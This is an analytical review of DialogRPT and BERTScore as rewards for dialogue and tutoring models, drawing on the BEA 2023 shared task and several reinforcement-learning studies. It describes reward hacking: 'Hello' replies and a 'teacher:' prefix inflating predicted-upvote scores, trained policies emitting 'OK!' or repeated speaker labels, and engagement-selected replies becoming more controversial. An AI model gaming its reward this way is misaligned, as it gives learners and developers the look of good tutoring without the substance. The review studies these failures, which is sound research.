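Gao and colleagues fitted the weights to human preferences. They showed annotators 1,000 pairs of machine-generated replies and asked which reply they would prefer to send or receive. Five annotators judged each pair. The fitted weights were 1.0 for updown, 0.48 for depth and −0.50 for width. In the table below, the first three numbers in each row are the published scores for replies to "I love NLP!", and the last column combines them using these weights, before any multiplication by human-likeness.

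| Reply | Width | Depth | Updown | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Me too! | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.18 |
| It's super useful and more and more powerful! | 0.054 | 0.164 | 0.296 | 0.35 |
| Can you tell me how it works? | 0.644 | 0.696 | 0.348 | 0.36 |
| Can anyone recommend a nice review paper? | 0.687 | 0.562 | 0.332 | 0.26 |
| (an offer of a free textbook, with a link) | 0.319 | 0.409 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

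The scores differ in plausible ways. A question about how NLP works could start a long discussion, so it gets the highest depth score, while many people could answer a request for a review paper directly. Removing the link marker from the textbook reply lowers its updown score only slightly, so the link alone doesn't explain the high score. Exact values depend on the model version. "Me too!" gets an updown score of 0.111 on the project page and 0.171 in the paper.

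Gao and colleagues interpret the negative weight on width as a preference for replies that don't address too broad an audience. That makes sense in a conversation between two people, where "Can anyone recommend…" sounds out of place. But width and depth are strongly correlated, and fitting two such scores together can give one a negative weight even when it is useful by itself. Width multiplied by human-likeness predicted the annotators' choices with 74.9 percent accuracy.

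The full ensemble predicted 79.2 percent of these choices, compared with 62.9 percent without the human-likeness factor. Updown multiplied by human-likeness reached 76.0 percent. The paper has no result for human-likeness alone, so these figures do not show how much the Reddit votes add to it. But they suggest that a developer who uses only updown from DialogRPT leaves out the factor that contributes most to agreement with human judges.

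### Upvotes as a measure of good conversation

Microsoft's model card describes updown's task as predicting which of two human responses gets more upvotes. Even a perfect prediction would measure something different from the quality of a reply in a private conversation, because the votes come from an audience reading a public thread. A useful link or a widely shared opinion can please that audience without helping the person who asked, and a correct explanation of the past tense might get few votes because only one reader needs it.

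The words associated with high and low feedback raise further doubts about using DialogRPT for tutoring. On average, comments with "great", "nice", "amazing" or "awesome" were followed by shorter discussions, and those with "awesome" and "wow" got fewer net upvotes. Comments with question words such as "why" and "how" were followed by longer discussions. DialogRPT scores whole replies, so these averages don't determine its output, but they suggest that a policy might learn to drop the short words of praise teachers use to encourage students. Rewarding questions could be useful, but a tutor might keep asking them to prolong the exchange instead of explaining anything.

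Further conversation can also be a sign that a reply has provoked someone. Pang, Roller and colleagues tested this with BlenderBot, a public chatbot, in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024). They trained classifiers on 3.1 million of its replies and what users did next. They then generated 20 candidate replies for each new turn and kept the one with the highest predicted score.

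Selecting replies by how likely the user was to answer raised the share of controversial messages from 17.0 to 24.5 percent and of unfriendly ones from 9.0 to 12.5 percent. Human judges didn't prefer these replies to BlenderBot's normal ones. Selecting instead for a joyful user reply of at least five words cut those shares to 8.5 and 6.0 percent, and the judges preferred the results by 9.5 percentage points. The classifiers were not DialogRPT, but predicting whether a user will answer resembles DialogRPT's width and depth tasks. Training a policy on such a signal could plausibly have stronger effects than choosing among 20 candidates did.

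DialogRPT's training votes reflect what Reddit users liked in 2011 and 2012, and the paper tests feedback prediction only on Reddit comments from 2013, so its scores are of limited use for judging other conversations. Human-vs-rand was also tested outside Reddit. Among 20 candidates, it ranked the real reply first in 62.1 percent of cases from everyday dialogues, 54.8 percent from Twitter and 47.9 percent from chats between people playing assigned characters, where guessing would give 5 percent. These results are evidence that its measure of relevance carries over to other settings to some extent, but they don't show whether updown's predictions do too.

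### Replies unlike the training data

The feedback models were trained only on comments that people had posted. Their training data contained no broken machine text, such as endless repetition or a list of popular words without grammar, so they could give such text low scores only because of what they learned from ordinary comments. Re-ranking is less exposed to this problem because the generator still proposes the candidates, but the preferred reply can still be clumsy. In an example on the project page, DialoGPT answers "Can we restart 2020?" and updown gives the highest score to "I think we should go back to the beginning, and start from the beginning." It gives a lower score to "Yes, we can.", although DialoGPT assigns that reply a higher probability.

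The human-vs-machine model mainly covers the kind of machine text that DialoGPT writes when it chooses among its most probable tokens. Microsoft Research reports an accuracy of about 98 percent on such replies. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later tested a classifier trained in the same supervised way against other methods of generation. It scored the human reply higher in 80.7 percent of pairs when DialoGPT always took the most probable token, but in only 45.8 percent, which is below chance, when DialoGPT sampled its tokens at random according to their probabilities. Reinforcement learning can change a policy's writing far more than this change in sampling did, and training against the classifier's score did produce ungrammatical replies that fooled it. Gao and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that the human-vs-machine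 model could learn from other kinds of bad examples, including excessive repetition.

Long conversations also fall outside the models' training data. The training setup limited the context and reply to 50 tokens combined and cut longer text from the beginning, so a 40-token reply would leave room for about ten tokens of context. In a tutoring chat, a model trained on such short inputs could easily miss what the student was trying to do several turns earlier.

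### Training on predicted upvotes

Gao and colleagues proposed using the ranking score as a reward in reinforcement learning but left this for future work, and few researchers seem to have tried it. One training reward in the BEA 2023 task included the updown score. Apart from that, the closest test is in *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which trained DialoGPT to answer Reddit comments. The reward was the sum of five scores, each between 0 and 1: fluency, safety, variety of words, and DialogRPT's depth and updown scores.

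Their method, advantage-based offline reinforcement learning, uses existing replies instead of asking the policy to write new ones. It computes the total reward R for each human reply y to a comment x and subtracts V(x), the reward that the starting model would be expected to get there. If the difference is negative, it discards the reply. Otherwise it changes the policy in the direction

(R − V(x)) · r · ∇ log π(y | x)

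where r is the ratio between the reply's probability under the current policy and under the starting model, with clipping as in PPO. Replies with a larger advantage also appear more often in training. The policy imitates only text that people wrote, so the method can't directly reinforce a strange new reply that happens to score well.

Baheti and colleagues trained on 88,000 pairs with highly upvoted replies. Their best variant, which applies the ratio token by token, raised the average updown score from 0.43 to 0.57 and the depth score from 0.47 to 0.62. Fluency rose from 0.92 to 0.93, safety from 0.84 to 0.88, and the proportion of distinct three-word sequences from 0.609 to 0.707. These gains make it unlikely that the model collapsed into repetitive or ungrammatical text. They are little evidence that its replies suit the conversation, because the reward left out DialogRPT's human-likeness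 models, and depth and updown hardly distinguish real replies from random ones. Baheti and colleagues used human judges for a different task but report only automatic scores for this one.

A second run used 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies. The starting model trained on these replies had an updown score of 0.39. After offline reinforcement learning, the best variant reached 0.49, higher than the 0.43 of the starting model trained on highly upvoted replies. Baheti and colleagues conclude that their method extracted useful examples from poor data, and it discarded about 48 percent of the downvoted replies. But users had downvoted the replies it kept too, and the reward included a model meant to predict users' votes. The higher score may reflect better replies or errors in that model, and only human ratings could show which.

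The same researchers also tried PPO, which trains the policy on scores for its own replies. The policy learned to produce generic replies that scored well on fluency, safety and word variety, but it didn't optimize for the two DialogRPT scores. The run shows that a policy may not learn from DialogRPT when it is summed with rewards that are easier to raise, but it doesn't show what happens when a policy strongly optimizes for predicted upvotes.

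Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) also trained on Reddit comments in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. One of their rewards came from an upvote model that only distinguished positive vote totals from negative ones. Their method learns how much reward to expect after each token and uses these estimates to adjust a supervised model's probabilities as it writes. It penalizes high estimates for tokens that are rare in the data, because the estimates can be wrong there. The researchers used their own upvote model, so the experiment supports learning from votes in general more than it supports DialogRPT.

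Peña and Nam used DialogRPT without reinforcement learning in *Engagement-based response generation for open-domain dialogue*, a Stanford student project. They used it to score Reddit comments from 2016 to 2018, then fine-tuned GPT-2 on the high-scoring ones. The generated comments scored 15 percent higher on average than human comments, but they found some of the generated comments nonsensical and others hateful. They attributed the hateful content to biases in the Reddit data, which selecting for high DialogRPT scores had evidently not removed.

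## Tests of the two scores on fixed replies

In the BEA 2023 task, the organisers scored tutoring replies with both BERTScore and DialogRPT, and people then judged some of the same replies. Some competing teams had chosen or adjusted their replies to score well. Other researchers have compared the two scores with human ratings of everyday conversation.

### The BEA 2023 task

*The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition built on the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus, a collection of online lessons in which a teacher chats with a learner of English. The organisers cut the lessons into excerpts of at most 100 tokens, the limit set by the corpus's licence, each ending with a message from the teacher. Each system received an excerpt without that last message and had to generate its own. In one excerpt, the student has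 just completed "plug it __?" with "in", and the teacher continues, "And when the battery is full, you need to ____ (disconnect it)". When excerpts overlapped, the organisers preferred those in which the teacher's message prompted the student to answer or supported the student's own attempt (scaffolding). The final test had 273 excerpts.

The organisers computed BERTScore with distilbert-base-uncased, a small encoder, and without idf weighting. They used DialogRPT's updown, human-vs-rand, human-vs-machine and weighted ensemble scores. They ranked each system overall by averaging its ranks on BERTScore F1 and the ensemble. Tack and colleagues chose BERTScore and DialogRPT because they were well known, easy to install and reproducible, whereas many other dialogue metrics were complicated to set up.

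Vasselli, Vasselli and colleagues (2023), in *NAISTeacher*, give the ensemble formula that they used:

(updown + 0.48 · depth − 0.50 · width) · ½ (human-vs-rand + human-vs-machine)

This formula gives the teachers' own replies nearly the same average as the leaderboard does, so the organisers probably used the same formula or a very similar one. It keeps the weights that Gao and colleagues fitted, but the second factor is now the average of two human-likeness scores. This weakens the protection against irrelevant replies. A reply that scores 0 on human-vs-rand and 1 on human-vs-machine still keeps half of its feedback score.

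Eight teams entered ten systems. The table lists them in leaderboard order, with the teachers' replies at the bottom.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Updown | Human-vs-rand | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAISTeacher (GPT-3.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| ADAIO (GPT-3) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 with "teacher:" added | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
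| S-ICL (GPT-3.5) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.36 |
| T5-base | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Alpaca | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Teachers' own replies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

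Seven of the ten systems have an F1 of 0.70 or 0.71, so the third decimal place largely decided their order on BERTScore. With only 273 excerpts, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The choice between precision and recall affected the ranking much more. NAISTeacher came first on recall but ninth on precision.

The ensemble adds little to updown here. Ranking the systems by updown alone gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, partly because the human-vs-machine score hardly varies. Every system scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on it, with NAISTeacher's replies at 1.00 and the teachers' own replies at 0.99. The human-vs-machine model's training data contained machine replies only from DialoGPT, and it evidently can't detect text from newer models.

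BERTScore and DialogRPT also ranked different methods higher. According to Tack and colleagues, the team RETUYT-InCo found that models fine-tuned on the lessons did better on BERTScore, while prompted models did better on DialogRPT. Vasselli and colleagues saw the same pattern: fine-tuning GPT-2 gave higher BERTScores, but prompting GPT-3.5 gave higher DialogRPT scores and replies that sounded much more like a teacher's. Across the ten systems, the rank correlation between F1 and the ensemble is about 0.62.

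### "Hello", "teacher:" and "plugged in"

RETUYT-InCo also tried answering "Hello" to every excerpt. Tack and colleagues report that this baseline scored best on both BERTScore precision and updown. The precision result shows the same weakness as the earlier example of the shortened reply "went", and F1 partly protects against it. Updown has no such protection because it barely takes relevance into account, so a developer who uses it as a reward needs another term to penalise an empty greeting.

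In the second case, a team at Cornell University submitted the same GPT-4 replies twice, once unchanged and once with "teacher:" in front of each. The prefix raised the average updown score from 0.40 to 0.52, although it can't have helped any student. This increase is larger than the gap between GPT-4's original replies and NAISTeacher's, which scored 0.48. Reddit comments rarely begin with a speaker's name and a colon, so DialogRPT's training data probably included few examples from which it could learn to treat the prefix as neutral.

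Human-vs-rand fell from 0.93 to 0.86 with the change, but in the formula above this lowers the human-likeness factor by only about 4 percent, while updown rose by 30 percent. The ensemble score rose from 0.36 to 0.47, the highest of all. BERTScore F1 stayed at 0.70.

The prefix also affected the human evaluation, because the organisers could afford to have people judge only the top three systems. The prefix moved GPT-4's replies from a mean rank of 6.0 to 3.0, level with ADAIO. Without the prefixed submission, S-ICL or OPT-2.7B would have taken third place in the human evaluation. Tack and colleagues concluded that both scores are sensitive to variations that are unrelated to teaching, and recommended that future editions use more accurate metrics designed for education.

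The third case comes from the Cornell team's own paper, *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* (Hicke, Masand and colleagues, 2023). In one dialogue, a student says that someone plugged the charger in. The teacher replies that this is bad and asks what the charger must be instead. The reference reply is "plugged out". BERTScore gives 0.91 to the wrong answer, "plugged in", and 0.90 to the right one, "disconnected".

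The wrong answer shares a word with the reference, and "in" and "out" occur in similar contexts, so the encoder may well give them similar vectors. BERTScore also doesn't use the teacher's question, which makes "plugged in" wrong. The reference is odd English, since most speakers would say "unplugged", and a second reference with that word might have raised the score of "disconnected". Hicke and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a problem, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur. But a wrong word should lower BERTScore more in a short reply like this one, because averaging dilutes the error less.

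### Complete answers and hints

NAISTeacher is a re-ranking system. Vasselli and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 several prompts for each excerpt and removed replies that contained profanity, asked for spoken practice or spoke as the student. From the rest, they kept the reply with the highest ensemble score. Over the whole test set, replies from single prompts had average ensemble scores between 0.35 and 0.41, and re-ranking raised the average to 0.46.

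Vasselli and colleagues read the results and found that DialogRPT often gave higher scores to replies that contained the correct answer than to replies that helped the student find it. In one excerpt, a student struggles to write a sentence about Australia's use of coal, and the teacher tells the student to continue from "Australia used". The system chose "Australia used approximately half of the electricity it produced from coal. Keep going!", which scored 0.68 but leaves the student little to do. Another candidate, which pointed out the verb form, explained how to correct "half Australia" and asked the student to revise the sentence, scored 0.50.

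This tendency makes sense for a model trained on Reddit votes, because people who ask a question on a forum usually want the answer, and so do others reading the thread. A teacher, however, may withhold the answer on purpose, and the organisers had favoured this kind of teaching when they selected excerpts.

One of the team's prompting methods shows the problem at both ends of the scale. The team generated a reply for every conversation, scored the replies with DialogRPT, and put the highest- and lowest-scoring ones into a new prompt as examples of an exceptional and a poor reply. The highest-scoring reply praised the student, corrected a sentence to "The International Space Station is built by NASA" and then turned to the student's hobbies, but it called "built" a present-tense verb when it is a past participle. The lowest-scoring reply sensibly asked the student for examples of British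 accents that people associate with being posh.

These two replies belong to different conversations, but DialogRPT was trained only to compare replies to the same context, so its training doesn't support using the scores this way. The method still worked by the competition's standards, as the new prompt raised the average ensemble score from 0.365 to 0.409 and BERTScore from 0.709 to 0.716. It also supplied 72 of the 273 replies in the final submission, more than any other prompt.

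A simple preference for long replies doesn't seem to explain these results. When Vasselli and colleagues asked for three to five sentences in two of their prompts, the ensemble score didn't rise for either. For one prompt, it fell from 0.363 to 0.348 even though the average length rose from 26 to 42 words. In another comparison, asking GPT-3.5 for three alternatives at once gave replies of about 24 words, close to the teachers' 23, while asking for one gave about 36. The team generally preferred the shorter replies, but the longer ones had slightly higher averages on both BERTScore and DialogRPT.

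DialogRPT is especially poorly suited to scoring a teacher's second message in a row, which happened in about 40 percent of the competition's development data, because it learned from replies to other people's comments, not from continuations of a speaker's own message. Vasselli and colleagues considered its scores for these excerpts unreliable. They also left the prompt with the high-scoring example out of this part of the system because that prompt often produced replies that sounded as if the student had spoken in between.

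### What human judges preferred

The human evaluation is the best evidence in favour of the two scores. The organisers recruited 298 native English speakers who worked in education or training. Each judge read an excerpt with two possible replies and chose which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed a better understanding of the student, and which would help the student more. The replies from three systems and the real teacher formed six pairs for each excerpt. Three people judged each pair, giving 4,914 comparisons. The organisers used a statistical model to turn these choices into ranks from 1 (best) to 4.

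NAISTeacher came first on all three questions. Its average ranks were 2.16 for sounding like a teacher, 2.07 for understanding the student and 1.87 for helping. The teachers' replies averaged 3.09 for helping. The ranks of four replies add up to ten, so the other two systems must have averaged about 2.5 on that question. ADAIO came second overall with the judges, as it had on the leaderboard.

NAISTeacher, which selected its replies with DialogRPT, produced tutoring that educators liked. But the competition does not show how much the re-ranking contributed, because NAISTeacher also had its own prompts and filters, and judges did not compare its final replies with randomly chosen candidates from the same prompts. Vasselli and colleagues say that the two scores together agreed with the judges, but that DialogRPT alone did not always do so.

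The matching order is also limited evidence. Three systems can be ranked in six ways, so a random ranking would match the leaderboard one time in six. The organisers had already used BERTScore and DialogRPT to select the three, and all three systems used large GPT models. It is unknown whether people would also have preferred ADAIO to OPT-2.7B, or Alpaca to T5-base.

DialogRPT's ensemble score for the teachers' own replies was 0.32, lower than the scores of eight of the ten systems. This low score is not clearly an error, because the judges agreed with it to some extent and ranked the teachers last on every question. Some commented that the teachers' typing errors, misspellings and missing capitals seemed unprofessional. An earlier study by Tack and Piech had found the opposite, with teachers ahead of the AI systems, but it used older systems and accepted any native English speaker as a judge.

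Teachers were also at a disadvantage because the judges saw only short excerpts. Hicke and colleagues note that replies in the corpus sometimes depend on information from outside the excerpt. A message that made sense to the student could therefore seem abrupt to a judge and get a low relevance score from human-vs-rand. The teachers scored 0.86 on human-vs-rand, lower than seven of the systems. The evaluation also measured only which replies looked better to educators who read a small part of a lesson, not whether students learned anything.

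The result is a particular problem for BERTScore, which gives its highest score to a copy of the teacher's reply. If the judges were right about these replies, a policy that maximised BERTScore perfectly would write the messages they liked least. However, no system came close to copying the references, and NAISTeacher had the highest F1 without any training on them. When replies are this far from the reference, making them more similar to it may still improve them.

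### Ratings of everyday conversation

In a larger test outside tutoring, *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) compared 23 metrics with human ratings on ten dialogue datasets. The table gives correlations for individual replies in the six datasets that have reference replies. It also includes METEOR, a 2005 measure of word overlap that accounts for word stems and synonyms. An asterisk marks a correlation that is not statistically significant.

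| Source of the dialogues | BERTScore | DialogRPT | METEOR | Best metric tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat (discussion of facts) | 0.298 | 0.120 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| PersonaChat (assigned characters) | 0.152 | −0.064* | 0.253 | 0.495 |
| ConvAI2 (based on PersonaChat) | 0.225 | 0.137 | 0.145 | 0.566 |
| DailyDialog (everyday topics) | 0.129 | −0.000* | 0.096* | 0.337 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.046* | 0.211 | 0.118 | 0.356 |
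| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 0.369 | 0.170 | 0.307 | 0.369 |

BERTScore did best on the Twitter data, where no other metric had a higher correlation with ratings, but even there it accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in ratings. If scores and ratings followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the higher-scored of two random replies was also the higher-rated one about 60 percent of the time. METEOR had a higher correlation than BERTScore on three of the six sets, so contextual vectors aren't always an advantage in dialogue.

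Yeh and colleagues suggest that the strength of the dialogue systems explains some of this pattern. The Twitter replies came from fairly simple models, which often wrote something plainly irrelevant, and comparison with a reference can catch that. Replies from better systems are harder to judge because several of them may be suitable. BERTScore handled these somewhat better than BLEU did, but metrics trained specifically on dialogue usually did better still. *USR* (2020), which introduced one of those metrics, had found much the same on Topical-Chat: METEOR or BERTScore was always the strongest of the other measures, but well behind the new one. (Mehri and Eskenazi developed USR, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

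DialogRPT's results varied more. Its correlation with ratings was 0.489 on a DailyDialog set that mixed human replies with those of a weak model, but −0.118 on conversations with Meena and Mitsuku, two much stronger chatbots. Yeh and colleagues separated replies written by a model from those retrieved from existing text. On the model-written replies, DialogRPT had a correlation of −0.082, compared with 0.182 for BERTScore. The two negative results are probably more relevant to DialogRPT's use as a reward, because the candidates a policy produces during training all come from one model and are often similar in quality. Although DialogRPT was trained with a 50-token limit, its agreement with ratings increased with the length of the context.

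Both scores correlate better with ratings when they are averaged over whole systems. On conversations with 20 advanced chatbots, DialogRPT had a correlation of only 0.076 with ratings of individual conversations, but 0.685 with the chatbots' average ratings. The higher figure is weak evidence that DialogRPT would work as a reward, and the same is true of BERTScore's whole-system results in translation.

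Differences in method could explain much of the gap between these weak correlations and Gao and colleagues' finding that the full DialogRPT ensemble predicted 79.2 percent of annotators' choices. Gao and colleagues compared two replies to the same context, as DialogRPT was trained to do, and fitted the ensemble's weights to preferences of the same kind. Yeh and colleagues calculated correlations over replies to many contexts, so arbitrary differences in DialogRPT's overall score level between conversations count as errors. Training methods that compare several replies to one prompt, such as GRPO, are closer to the conditions in which DialogRPT did well.

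Gao and colleagues tested how well different methods could tell real Reddit replies from random ones. BERTScore reached 68.5 percent, only 3.4 points above single-word BLEU, so recognising paraphrases added little to counting shared words. A version of DialoGPT that measured how well each reply predicted the preceding comment got 77.5 percent without any reference replies. DialogRPT reached 88.6 percent, partly because this was the human-vs-rand model, which had been trained for the same task on data from the same site.

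### From known faults to training

The faults found in these tests would probably affect training in different ways. A policy could learn to use "Hello" and "teacher:" to raise its reward, and both are easy to find by sampling. Vasselli and colleagues had to remove "Teacher:" from some of GPT-3.5's replies, so a language model can produce the prefix without being rewarded for it. If a policy trained on updown sometimes wrote the prefix, training would tend to make it more common. Whether it spread to most replies would depend on how often it appeared at the start of training, on the KL penalty and on the other parts of the reward. Including BERTScore F1 in the reward might discourage "Hello" but would do little to discourage the prefix, which left F1 unchanged.

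In the "plugged in" example, by contrast, the right and wrong answers score almost the same, so a policy gains very little by choosing the wrong one but isn't trained to choose the right one either. A preference for complete answers is an intermediate case, since a policy could raise its score by giving away more of each exercise while its replies remained fluent and relevant.

Tests on fixed replies can't show which of these changes a given training run will produce. The correlations with human ratings are also weak evidence of how BERTScore or DialogRPT would score replies unlike any written by people or existing systems.

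## Two training experiments from the BEA 2023 task

Two teams in the BEA 2023 task trained models directly on the competition's metrics. One used BERTScore F1 as the only reward, and the other used BERTScore F1 and updown in equal parts. These are the most direct tests of the two scores as rewards for dialogue, but they are small. None of the trained models was among the top three systems, so nobody judged their replies, and the only evidence is a few printed replies and automatic scores that partly conflict.

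### BERTScore as the only reward

Huber, Niklaus and Handschuh (2023), in *Enhancing Educational Dialogues*, trained T5-base (220 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). Each model generated a reply to an excerpt, and its reward was the BERTScore F1 between that reply and the teacher's. BERTScore used the same encoder as the leaderboard, distilbert-base-uncased. The team entered only the T5 model in the competition. After it placed seventh, they also trained GPT-2.

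Huber and colleagues wanted to train on the same measure that the organisers would use for evaluation, so they chose among the competition's metrics. They rejected updown because they suspected it was open to reward hacking, and the "Hello" and "teacher:" results support this suspicion. They rejected human-vs-rand and human-vs-machine because both exceeded 0.95 early in training, leaving little room for improvement. They also tried the average of all the metrics but soon dropped it because it performed badly, though they give no figures.

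Human-likeness scores that are close to their maximum can't rise much, but they can fall, as both did in these runs. A reward that includes them would discourage the policy from changes that lower them.

Huber and colleagues used NLPO, a version of PPO that masks unlikely tokens, with the software library from the researchers who proposed it. They were encouraged by Ramamurthy and colleagues' finding that a model with 220 million parameters could outperform one with 3 billion. But that smaller model had supervised training on the task before NLPO, whereas Huber and colleagues started directly from general pretrained models. The KL penalty therefore kept each policy close to a model that had not been trained to write as a teacher. Without such training, GPT-2 continues a transcript and can just as easily write the student's next turn as the teacher's.

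The runs were also short. According to the documentation for AllenAI's RL4LMs library, each iteration collects a set number of generated tokens. With the printed settings of 128 tokens per iteration and 100 iterations, a run covers 12,800 tokens. During training, T5 had to write at least 20 tokens per reply and GPT-2 at least 12, so T5 could generate at most about 640 complete replies and GPT-2 about 1,070. By comparison, one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs used two million texts.

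The table gives the average scores on the 273 test excerpts, as Huber and colleagues calculated them.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Updown | Human-vs-rand | Human-vs-machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base before training | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| T5-base after training | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 before training | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
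| GPT-2 after training | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Training had no visible effect on T5's F1, because a 0.05 rise in precision offset a 0.04 fall in recall. GPT-2's F1 rose by 0.05, a large gain on a leaderboard where all ten systems scored between 0.64 and 0.71. Almost all of this gain came from precision, which rose by 0.09 while recall rose by 0.01. Both models learned to write tokens that closely match something in the teacher's reply, but they covered little or no more of that reply.

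### The replies behind the scores

Huber and colleagues print replies to the first five test excerpts, so they probably didn't select the examples for quality. After training, T5 answered three of the five with "yes!", "ok?" and "OK!". It wrote "ok?" after the teacher had asked the student to fill in the missing verb in a sentence about a train leaving at 9:30. These replies fit the rise in precision and the fall in recall, since a short, common reply has few words that could fail to match.

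It is less clear that the reward taught T5 to be brief. Because of the 20-token minimum in training, the policy never received a reward for a reply as short as "OK!" The team evidently lifted the minimum for the test. The untrained model's replies to the same excerpts, such as "Maybe some of them were too young!", were also short, though mostly longer than the trained model's.

GPT-2's replies are worse. It answered the second excerpt with "teacher:" and then wrote "teacher." on each of the next two lines. It answered the third with "student:..." three times. It began its reply to the first as the student, with "Yes, that's right". Huber and colleagues note that GPT-2 was especially prone to speaking as the student and that this did little harm to its scores. They found that ending the prompt with "teacher:" made the models answer as the teacher first, but they didn't use this in the evaluation,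 to leave the task unchanged.

Greedy matching is a likely reason such text scores well, since a policy that has to fill 12 tokens can repeat a safe token without losing precision. Dots are fairly safe in this corpus, and two of the five printed teacher replies contain a run of them. The reward for GPT-2 also left speaker labels in place, whereas the reward for T5 removed them before scoring. If the references carried the label "teacher:", repeating it would have given GPT-2 an easy match, but whether they did is unclear from the description of the data.

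It is unclear from the printed replies whether training caused the repetition. Huber and colleagues show T5's replies from before training but not GPT-2's, and an untrained GPT-2 could well repeat speaker labels when it has to continue a chat. But the replies do show that BERTScore failed to correct the fault. With the same encoder, this policy reached an F1 of 0.71, the same as the leaderboard score of NAISTeacher, whose replies the human judges liked best. The two human-likeness scores were also high despite the repetition, averaging 0.98 and 0.96.

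### High scores on the other metrics

Huber and colleagues say their model scored highly on the other metrics although they trained it on only one. The scores are high, but they were already high before training, and all three DialogRPT averages fell for both models. T5's updown score fell by 0.12, and its human-vs-machine score fell to 0.88, lower than that of any system on the leaderboard. GPT-2's scores fell by less, but its human-vs-machine score on the validation excerpts dropped from 1.00 to 0.90.

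The teachers' own replies averaged only 0.37 on updown on the leaderboard, so a policy that came to write more like a teacher might lose predicted upvotes. A lower updown score therefore isn't necessarily a worse result. The same could be true of human-vs-rand, on which the teachers scored 0.86. But writing more like a teacher can't explain the fall in human-vs-machine, because the teachers scored 0.99 and both policies moved away from that value.

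The claim is also based on the leaderboard, where Huber and colleagues report an average rank of 5.38 and first place for the "maximum" of the weighted DialogRPT ensemble. This maximum appears to be the highest score of any single reply, and one good score among 273 replies is weak evidence of the model's quality.

Tack and colleagues list the team's entry as "Untrained", with an F1 of 0.67. It ranks 6, 8, 8, 3, 3, 10 and 4 on the seven published measures. Including its first place for the maximum, its average rank is 5.38, so this is clearly the entry that Huber and colleagues describe as their trained T5. But its leaderboard scores match neither version of T5 in their own table. For example, the organisers give it an updown score of 0.41, while the team reports 0.62 before training and 0.50 after.

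Neither paper explains the label or the difference. The label may be left over from an earlier submission, or the team may have submitted replies from a model without reward training. Random variation in the generated replies is unlikely to explain the difference, because the scores are averaged over 273 excerpts. It is therefore unclear whether anyone outside the team has scored the trained T5, and the organisers never scored the trained GPT-2. The team also found an error in how it had split T5's training and validation data, and left those validation results out of the paper.

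### BERTScore and updown in equal parts

The second team was Hicke and colleagues at Cornell University, whose GPT-4 replies reached the human evaluation with "teacher:" in front. In the same paper, they trained Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had tuned to follow instructions, first with supervised training on the lessons and then with PPO. The reward was half the BERTScore F1, with roberta-large as the encoder, plus half the updown score.

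Their appendix gives two conflicting sets of settings. The list in the text allows 512 tokens of conversation and 100 tokens of reply, with five passes over each batch. The printed configuration file allows 100 tokens of conversation and replies of 9 to 20 tokens, with one pass. The file also specifies the model as Flan-T5-small, the smallest in the series, a detail missing from the main text.

The configuration file truncates long conversations on the right, which removes their end. Huber and colleagues measured the training excerpts with T5's tokenizer and found an average length of 99 tokens and a maximum of 201, so a limit of 100 would truncate many of them. If the file describes the actual run, the policy's input may often have lacked the student's last message.

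The KL penalty in the file was very weak at the beginning of training, which left the policy a good deal of freedom. With a coefficient of 0.001, a reply that had become a thousand times as probable as it was at the start would lose only 0.007 of reward. AllenAI describes this coefficient as a starting value, which the library then adjusts to keep the divergence near a target of 2.0.

Hicke and colleagues report the following averages. They label the second score only "DialogRPT", but updown is the only DialogRPT model in the configuration.

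| Model | Validation: BERTScore | Validation: DialogRPT | Test: BERTScore | Test: DialogRPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Large, supervised | 0.94 | 0.63 | not reported | not reported |
| DialoGPT Large, supervised | 0.94 | 0.64 | not reported | not reported |
| Flan-T5, supervised and then PPO | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

They infer from the good validation scores that the model hacked its reward, and from the poor test scores that it overfitted the validation set.

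### Hacking, overfitting or neither

The validation scores are weak evidence of hacking because models without reward training did about as well. The two supervised models had higher BERTScores than Flan-T5, and GPT-4's DialogRPT score was only 0.02 below Flan-T5's. Hicke and colleagues don't report results for Flan-T5 with supervised training alone, so it is unclear whether PPO raised either score, or by how much.

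The test scores are evidence against the idea that the policy had learned to exploit updown. If it had, empty greetings and speaker labels should have raised the score on the test excerpts too. Instead, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.34 on new conversations, which looks more like the result of memorised replies or of a change in how the team computed the score.

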